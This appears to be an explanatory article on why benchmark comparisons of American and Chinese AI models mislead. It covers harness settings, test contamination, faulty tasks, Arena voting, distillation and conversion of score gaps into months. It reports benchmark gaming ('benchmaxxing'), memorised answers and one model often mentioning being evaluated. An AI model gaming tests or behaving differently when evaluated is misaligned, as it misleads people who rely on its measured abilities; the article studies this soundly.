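American developers' figures need the same checks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in its opening lines that the new model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, without mentioning the harness. The model also had a score of 62.7 percent on the same test that day.

Both figures appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead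 of cutting them off.

Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7 percent, for about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, it reached 99.9 percent for about $19,000, and it scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

OpenAI had argued for such a harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. They recommend these settings because OpenAI's products use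 them.

That argument is fair if the question is what a customer can get from the model. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between developers, and now reports both results with labels. Comparisons become misleading when people mix the two. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it had published the same comparison without the caveat. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

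CAISI avoided one of these problems with V4 Pro by preserving the model's internal reasoning, as DeepSeek recommends. Comparing Astra with a Chinese model on ARC-AGI-3 would need similar care. If the comparison used Astra's 99.9 percent and the Chinese model's score in the Standard harness, up to 37 points of the apparent American lead would come from the software around the model.

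## Checking whether a test still measures ability

An evaluator can test two models under identical settings and still learn little about which is better. The models may have seen the test questions in training, or the answer key may contain errors. A test can also become so easy for current models that a weak one scores nearly as high as a strong one. Researchers have found these problems in widely used benchmarks, and these problems affect both American and Chinese models.

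### Test questions in the training data

Developers can contaminate a model with test questions without meaning to, because they train it on huge amounts of text from the web, where most benchmarks are also published. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for such text, reports that a search of DCLM-baseline, a public training collection, found 27.7 percent of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers have run on nearly every new model.

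Test questions are hard to remove from training data because they also circulate in other forms. When the American chip company Nvidia cleaned the training data for its models, it found problems from the mathematics test MATH-500 translated into Chinese. Some of them asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that a search for matching text misses such versions, but a model can still learn the answer from them.

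Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions, for example by training it on thousands of similar problems they write. People in the field call this "benchmaxxing". It can teach the model real skills, but the score may rise much more than the model's ability on other work.

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model reciting test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for questions from 20 benchmarks in the output of four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If it produced another question from the same benchmark, word for word and with the official answer, they counted that question as leaked.

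Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions. It even copied a spelling mistake, "examble". It also recited 35 percent of the main GPQA set, from which GPQA Diamond is drawn. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Developer | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
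|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The recalculated average probably understates its ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. A model with a low leak rate may still have trained on the test, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

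All four models are Chinese, which may partly reflect what outsiders can test. The method needs a base model that anyone can run, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind GPT and Claude.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Outsiders can check a closed model by comparing its scores on old tasks with its scores on tasks written after its training ended. If the new tasks are equally hard, a large drop suggests that the old score came partly from memory or from training toward the test.

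Mathematics contests are useful for this because they produce new problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions, running most models close to the date of each contest. It also found strong signs that most leading models had trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest that developers often use as a benchmark.

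The weakness of this method is that contests are short. The AIME has 30 problems a year, and Balunovic and colleagues asked each model for four answers to each. They estimate the random error in a score from the share of correct answers, *p*, and the number of answers, *N*:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

With 30 problems and four answers to each, *N* is 120. For a model that gets 90 percent right, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the margin of error is about five points either way. The real margin is wider because a model's four answers to one problem tend to be right or wrong together. A drop of five points from one year's exam to the next could easily be chance.

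Programming benchmarks can be renewed too, but someone has to write the new tasks. The company Datacurve wrote 113 for its benchmark DeepSWE and, according to Epoch AI, never added the solutions to the public software projects the tasks were based on. The new tasks separated models much more than older ones had. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 30 points of each other on the earlier SWE-bench Pro, but VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a 70-point range on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led with 70 percent, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 got 24 percent, the same as OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

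DeepSWE's own tasks may not have stayed fresh for long. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could solve 83.8 percent of the 89 DeepSWE tasks that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used for a comparison. Its score fell to 68.0 percent on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those 89 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Scores may have dropped partly because the changes made the tasks harder. The comparison included no American model, so it can't show whether Chinese models' scores drop more than American models' scores.

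They found more specific evidence in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check the model's work. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the older Kimi K3. These counts depend on another language model's judgement, but K3.1 Pro is unlikely to have guessed all four ranges.

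### Whether one country's models are worse affected

The best evidence about American models comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, for up to 15 turns per task, to find out how much of the benchmark they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI, which tested no Chinese models, concluded that all three had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

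*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models from both countries on questions about real events, measuring how much more accurate each model was on events settled before its training data ended than on later ones. Claude Sonnet had the largest difference, 26 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini the smallest, five points. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 56 percent on the earlier events and 40 percent on the later ones, a difference of 16 points. But its earlier score comes from only 27 questions, so the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points either way. Qwen 2.5 7B is also a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to the best Chinese models today.

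Two evaluators got different results when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. In Artificial Analysis's runs, Chinese models scored an average of about 21 percent lower on the 2025 test than on the 2024 test, and Western models about 10 percent lower. In Vals's runs, both groups scored about 11 percent lower. These averages mix strong and weak models, and the two evaluators tested different sets of models.

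Some observers suspect that Kimi K3's benchmark scores overstate its ability. Clark wrote that its brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", but this is an impression, and he co-founded one of Moonshot's competitors. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company blog post, reports that K3 refers to being evaluated far more often than Claude and GPT models do. Heavy training on test-like tasks could cause this habit, but the habit doesn't show that K3's scores are inflated.

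This evidence doesn't show whether Chinese models are affected more than American ones, or equally. OpenAI looked for memorised test material only in American models, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for it only in Chinese ones, and the comparisons that included both countries gave conflicting or very uncertain results. To find out, someone would have to run the leading models from both countries on original and rewritten versions of the same tasks, in the same harness. CAISI's held-out tests, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, can't answer this because they also test different skills from the public benchmarks.

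### Tasks with mistakes in them

OpenAI also looked for faulty tasks in its review of SWE-bench Verified. Engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an older model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

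These faults limit what a model can score by ability alone. About 82 of the 138 problems were faulty, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a better model could fairly have beaten it by only about 3 points.

A model that has memorized the official solution to a faulty task can still pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. On tasks like this, a model that saw the solution in training can score higher than a more capable one.

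OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so weak that they passed incomplete fixes. Human reviewers found weak tests in 9.4 percent of the tasks.

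SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter ones for 251 of its 500 tasks. The five highest-ranked agents, each a model with its harness, lost an average of 14.6 points, and every agent in the top 30 changed rank. Agents with nearly equal scores trade places easily, so the rank changes alone don't prove that the old ranking was badly wrong. But a lead of a point or two on SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence of greater ability. CAISI's April tests gave GPT-5.5 a seven-point lead over V4 Pro on this benchmark, which is also small compared with the faults that OpenAI and *SWE-ABS* found.

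Mistakes in a benchmark don't always change how models rank. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, apparently because the errors had lowered most models' scores by about the same amount. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is another weakness when using it to compare developers.

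To fix a test with faulty tasks, evaluators need to audit the tasks and rerun all the models on the corrected version. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected FrontierMath with an old model's score on the original would attribute to the new model any gain that came from Epoch AI's corrections.

Repairing a test can introduce a new bias. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the "HARD" subset of the revised SWE-bench Pro. This subset has 51 tasks, each of which at least two of five reference model families failed. Selecting tasks this way lowers those families' scores, partly because some of the failures were bad luck. A model from outside the five families may therefore look better against them than it should.

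### Scores near the ceiling

Even a test without mistakes stops separating models once most of its questions are easy for all of them, a problem called saturation. Suppose two models can both answer the same 90 questions on a 100-question test. Of the other ten, the stronger model answers nine and the weaker one four. They score 99 and 94 percent, and a journalist could call them nearly level. On a new test of only questions like those last ten, they would score 90 and 40 percent.

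The usual sign of saturation is that the leading models' scores are close together and close to the maximum. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 percent on each of the three mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation. Both models can clearly solve contest problems of this kind, but they missed too few for the scores to show whether they are equally good at mathematics. If a claim that China has caught up rests on tests like these, a harder test could overturn it.

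*LoLBench* (2026) is one such test for programming. Models have to make 100 large changes to existing software, working from proposals that average about 5,000 words. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 14 percent of the changes and Kimi K3 completed 4 percent. Both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, which may suit Opus 5 better.

A very hard test has the opposite problem, because scores bunch together near zero and a few tasks can make a large relative difference. Opus 5 completed three and a half times as many LoLBench tasks as Kimi K3. But LoLBench grades each task with many smaller tests, and Opus 5 passed 53 percent of those that check the requested change, only 1.6 times Kimi K3's 33 percent. Completed tasks are the better measure for someone who wants finished software, but the partial results better show the gap between the models' skills.

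### Votes on Arena

Arena avoids fixed questions altogether. Visitors type their own requests, and they learn which two models replied only after they have voted. Arena then gives each model a rating that fits its wins and losses against all the others. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

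This formula helps interpret the 2.7 percent American lead that Stanford reported from Arena's ratings. If the best model has a rating of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so the American model would win about 56 percent of its contests with the Chinese one. The 2.7 percent figure means little by itself because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the models would win as often as before.

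A test scored by voters has no answer key to leak, but voters often judge things other than ability. They may prefer a longer or friendlier reply, and many can't tell whether the answer to a difficult question is correct. Developers can train models to suit these preferences. Arena offers ratings adjusted for length and formatting to reduce the preferences' effect on scores.

Some developers have also had more chances than others to find out what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from Arena's contests. In an experiment, training on such data raised scores on a test drawn from Arena's questions by up to 112 percent.

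Testing many versions can raise a rating even if they are all equally good. Suppose there are 27 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes typically moves each rating by about ten points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct that error, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that best suits Arena's voters.

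Arena disputed parts of the study and said any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted. The companies the study names as benefiting most are American, and the study found that developers of open models received less data. If these practices continued, they would have made the American lead on Arena look larger than it was.

The model rated on Arena may differ from the one released to the public. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The rated model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the public version to its ranking, where it came 32nd. Readers relying on an Arena rank, including Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding, should check that the rated version is the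 one people can use. Even then, the rank measures voters' preferences, so a claim about ability needs support from tests with checkable answers.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends the model (the "teacher") many requests, saves the replies, and trains a "student" model, usually a weaker one, to produce similar replies. If the developer can see only the teacher's text, as with a closed model, the student learns from that text alone. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

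A distilled ability is real and useful if the student can solve new problems of the same kind. But the student learns mainly from the requests that its developer chose to send to the teacher model. If those were mostly coding and mathematics problems like the ones in popular benchmarks, its benchmark scores could rise much more than its ability at other work.

Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, it scored 32 percent, while the leading American models scored 76 percent. The Decoder suggests that training on Claude's answers may explain this gap. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a developer that collected Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill.

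This is a hypothesis, and there are other explanations. Moonshot may have put little effort into teaching Kimi K3 to hack, or American companies may have put a lot into teaching their own models. Blocked requests wouldn't explain why another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did badly at abstract reasoning and at rewriting programs, since Anthropic has no obvious reason to block requests for either. A good test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two versions on common and unfamiliar tasks. Neither the accusers nor the accused have published such a test for these models.

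In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If these figures are right, distillation from Claude (training a model on Claude's outputs) probably mattered much less for DeepSeek than for the other two. Anthropic based its account on its own records, which outsiders can't check.

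Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of Kimi K3's training.

On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* calls this the US government's most comprehensive report on the subject yet. The Chinese government replied that many AI companies use distillation and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations". Lizzi Lee of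 the Asia Society Policy Institute said that the agencies' charge was narrower than that reply implied, because it was about unauthorised access to restricted models. She added that the allegations were still contested.

The article includes no reply from the companies. DeepSeek had earlier been suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. In material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature* on the model R1, it denied doing so deliberately but said the web pages in its training data included text written by those models. This kind of accidental distillation is hard for any developer to avoid, since so much text on the web now comes from AI models.

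Around the time of the agencies' statement, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, The Korea Times reports. This would be different from distillation and a more serious problem for comparing models, because a test of an online service that sometimes used Claude to answer would partly measure Claude. An evaluator can rule this out by downloading the model's weights and running them on other machines, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.

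## Combining many tests and turning a gap into months

Contamination, faulty tasks and saturation affect some tests more than others, and no test covers everything a model can do, so evaluators who want an overall comparison combine many tests into one score per model. A plain average of the percentages wouldn't work well, because few models have been run on every test, and a model that wasn't run on the hardest ones would get too high an average. An average also treats a rise from 50 to 55 percent as equal to a rise from 94 to 99 percent, although the second removes five of every six remaining errors.

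### Ability, difficulty and odds

CAISI's combined score and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who have sat different exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ (theta), and each task a difficulty, δ (delta), on the same scale. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

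*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, two to 88 percent and three to 95 percent. Each extra unit adds less because the chance can't pass 100 percent.

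The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1, and a 90 percent chance means odds of 9. Under the formula, the odds are e^(θ − δ), so if models A and B attempt the same task:

odds for A ÷ odds for B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The ratio of the two models' odds does not depend on the task's difficulty. If A has five times B's odds on an easy task, it has five times B's odds on a hard one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists this property, "specific objectivity", among the reasons the formula has a special status in the field. It lets an evaluator compare two models that attempted different tasks, provided other models' results show how hard those tasks are. But it is a strong assumption, because it does not allow for a model that is good at mathematics and bad at hacking.

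The evaluator can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. These estimates depend on each other, but the computer can estimate both together because each model attempts many tasks and many models attempt each task.

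CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including the nine it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If every task had counted equally, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, would have had far more influence than a mathematics contest. CAISI prevented this by giving equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. If the same weighting were applied to only the nine reported benchmarks, each of the 285 cyber challenges would count three and a half times as much as one SWE-bench task.

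CAISI also used the method to fill a gap in its data, since V4 Pro's cyber score comes from only a subset of the challenges. An evaluator can use other models' results to estimate the difficulty of every challenge, then estimate a model's ability from the ones it attempted and predict its results on the rest. This is reasonable if the challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro.

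### CAISI's 460-point gap

CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. It describes 200 points as a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. This is a rounded version of Arena's scale, known as Elo, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten and 200 points by about 3.2. The gap in odds is therefore:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. The difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is. Each of CAISI's two scores has a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the gap is between 420 and 500 points and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

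| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that V4 Pro solves it | Range from the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 85–90% |
| 90% | 39% | 34–45% |
| 50% | 7% | 5–8% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.6–1% |

A customer with easy work would hardly notice the difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, but V4 Pro would be almost useless for tasks at the limit of GPT-5.5's ability.

The same arithmetic is useful for checking smaller gaps. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with a margin of 46 points. V4 Pro scored 51 points higher, give or take 54, so we can't tell from CAISI's tests which is more capable.

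These margins cover only random error in the results on the tasks CAISI chose, not the possibility that another equally sensible set of tests would have given a different result.

The fourteenfold gap in odds is also much larger than the gaps calculated from CAISI's percentages. On the cyber test, where GPT-5.5 got 71 percent and V4 Pro got 32, the odds differ by a factor of about 5, and on PortBench the factor is 4.5. At least part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty. Suppose GPT-5.5 has a 99 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 50 percent chance on each task in the other half, and its odds are 14 times V4 Pro's on every task. GPT-5.5 would average about 75 percent and V4 Pro about 47, and the odds calculated from those averages would differ by a factor of only 3.3.

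Mixed difficulty explains the results less convincingly on SWE-bench Verified, where scores of 81 and 74 percent give an odds ratio of 1.5, and on the PUMaC mathematics contest, where both models got 96 percent. Faulty tasks that no model can pass fairly may have narrowed the gap on SWE-bench. But it seems more likely that V4 Pro is much further behind in some subjects than in others. A single ability score can't show that, so the factor of 14 is a kind of average over CAISI's tests and a poor predictor of the gap on any one type of work.

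### Joining tests that different models have taken

The ECI works with a model's percentage on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is close to CAISI's but adds a slope, α (alpha), for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most tasks to passing most within a short time. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, the slope is shallow.

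The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have been tested on only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the index in detail. That version used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 50 percent on the easier benchmark and 27 percent on the harder one. Under the formula, the harder benchmark must be 10 points more difficult. If a second model has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50 percent, it must be 10 points more capable than the first, and the formula predicts that it would score 73 percent on the easier benchmark. With real data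 the links never agree perfectly, so a computer calculates the values that fit all the scores as closely as possible.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for AI models, as Epoch AI points out, so a puzzle any child could solve may count as very hard. Difficulty is least certain for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

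The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the score, with a 90 percent interval. A model needs at least four results between 10 and 90 percent to qualify, because results near either end of the scale provide little information about ability.

Combining test results does not remove the problems in them. Many of the results come from outside sources that ran different models in different harnesses, and some come from the developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards that publish every result. Google DeepMind paid for the original research and two of its employees helped write the paper, although Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

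### Why percentages mislead

Item response theory doesn't fix the zero of the scale or the size of a point. For example, adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. Epoch AI chose its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Because this scale has no natural zero, two scores can be meaningfully compared by their difference in points but not by percentage.

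Percentages can badly misrepresent the gap between two models. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, so GPT-4 was 40 percent lower. On the ECI, GPT-4 has about 126 points to GPT-5's 150, so it is only 16 percent lower, even though the gap in ability is about the same.

The 2.7 percent American lead on Arena, a gap of about 40 points, has the same weakness. A claim that V4 Pro is 37 percent behind GPT-5.5, based on their CAISI scores of 800 and 1,260 points, would have it too.

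Arena's 40 points and CAISI's 460 can't be compared, even though both use the Elo scale, because Arena's points measure the odds that a voter prefers one model's reply, while CAISI's measure the odds of solving a task. A model could solve far more tasks than its rival and still win only slightly more votes, because many voters ask for things that both models do well.

The percentage of tasks solved does have a real zero, but the same difference in ability produces different percentage gaps on different tests. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks. Scores rise with ability at a slope of 0.08 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 on ARC-AGI, an abstract-reasoning test. A model with an ability score of 145 is expected to get 49 percent on WeirdML and 48 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 is expected to get 59 percent and 72 percent. A newspaper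 could therefore report a gap of either 10 or 24 percentage points between the same two models, depending on the test.

ECI points don't convert to odds at a fixed rate either, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. A gap of 8 points multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and 5.4 on ARC-AGI. Comparing the points with METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete also gives them a practical meaning. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of that length. At this rate, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. The two measures correlate fairly well across the models that have both, but a model trained heavily for benchmarks could depart from this pattern.

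### Two ways to get from points to months

An evaluator can match dates, which means looking for the time when the leading side had the score that the follower has now. The alternative is to divide the gap by the leader's rate of progress:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the leader gains in a year

Matching dates relies on what the leader did, but the answer can jump because companies release models at irregular intervals. Dividing the gap by a rate of progress smooths out the jumps, but it assumes progress is steady. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months at the newer rate and 16 months at the older one.

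Random error has little effect on the lag calculated from CAISI's figures. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the 40-point margin of error equals about three weeks of progress.

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026 shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the method. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, which seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take 6.9 months, and even at 15 points a year they should take 6.4. The 90 percent interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

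The explanation is in how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up:

1. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest score so far.
2. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. It repeats this many times.
3. It compares the open model with each earlier leader in every one of these recalculations. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.
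4. The lag is the time since the last day on which the leading model was one that the open model had caught up with.

An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that beats it in 95 percent of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, had 151.6 points when it came out on 20 April 2026. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so comparing scores alone gives a lag of five months. But GPT-5.2 Pro, which led from 11 December until early February, was only 2.6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in one recalculation out of 20, the lag runs from 4 February instead and is two and a half months.

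Epoch AI gets an average lag of six months when it requires a strictly higher score. This is close to the 6.4 to 6.9 months that the rate of progress implies, and the uneven timing of releases could easily account for the difference. Six months is a better central estimate than four, which is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

The 5 percent rule also makes open models look closer to the frontier when scores are noisier, because an open model will then beat a stronger one by luck more often and seem to have matched more leaders. An index built from fewer or worse tests would therefore shrink the apparent gap even if the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China avoids this by using a one-point tolerance, which corresponds to a little less than a month at the current rate.

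### DeepSeek-R1: one score and several lags

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives it 139.7 points, with a 90 percent interval from 137.3 to 140.8. Epoch AI also publishes a trend line for the leading models, which makes it possible to turn each of these numbers into a date:

| R1's score | Date the trend line reached it | R1's lag at release |
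|---|---|---|
| 140.8 (top of the interval) | 12 December 2024 | 1.3 months |
| 139.7 (central estimate) | 14 November 2024 | 2.2 months |
| 137.3 (bottom of the interval) | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months |

An interval of only three and a half points on a score of about 140 translates to a lag of anywhere from five weeks to more than four months. That range is too narrow because it treats the trend line as exact, while real models score above and below it. For a new leading model in mid-November 2024, Epoch AI's 90 percent range was about 136 to 143 points.

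Matching dates gives a different result. OpenAI's o1-mini led the index with 136.6 points from 12 September 2024 until 17 December, when OpenAI released o1, which scored 142.7. R1's score falls between them. The last day on which the best American model scored no higher than R1 was 16 December, so R1 was five weeks behind. But o1-mini, the best earlier leader that R1 had overtaken, was more than four months old when R1 was released, so someone could fairly report either figure.

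The five weeks also look more certain than they are. R1's whole interval falls between the scores of o1-mini and o1, so any score within it gives the same date and the same lag. The lag stays the same because the American frontier made one big jump in those months, so this isn't evidence that the lag is precise.

CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro and the four-month figure for R1 both count from the release of the model that each one matched, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5. Counting from the day a better American model replaced GPT-5 at the frontier would give a shorter lag. CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's best models and again found a usual American lead of about eight months, so its conclusion doesn't depend only on the choice of starting date.

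A lag also grows each day until the follower releases a better model. R1 remained the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index until DeepSeek updated it on 28 May 2025. If we match dates for each day of that period, the lag rises from 35 days to 162 and averages a little over three months. Epoch AI reports averages like this for countries and for open models, while news stories about a new release usually give the lag on the first day, when it is lowest.

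### Which tests, which weights and how many abilities

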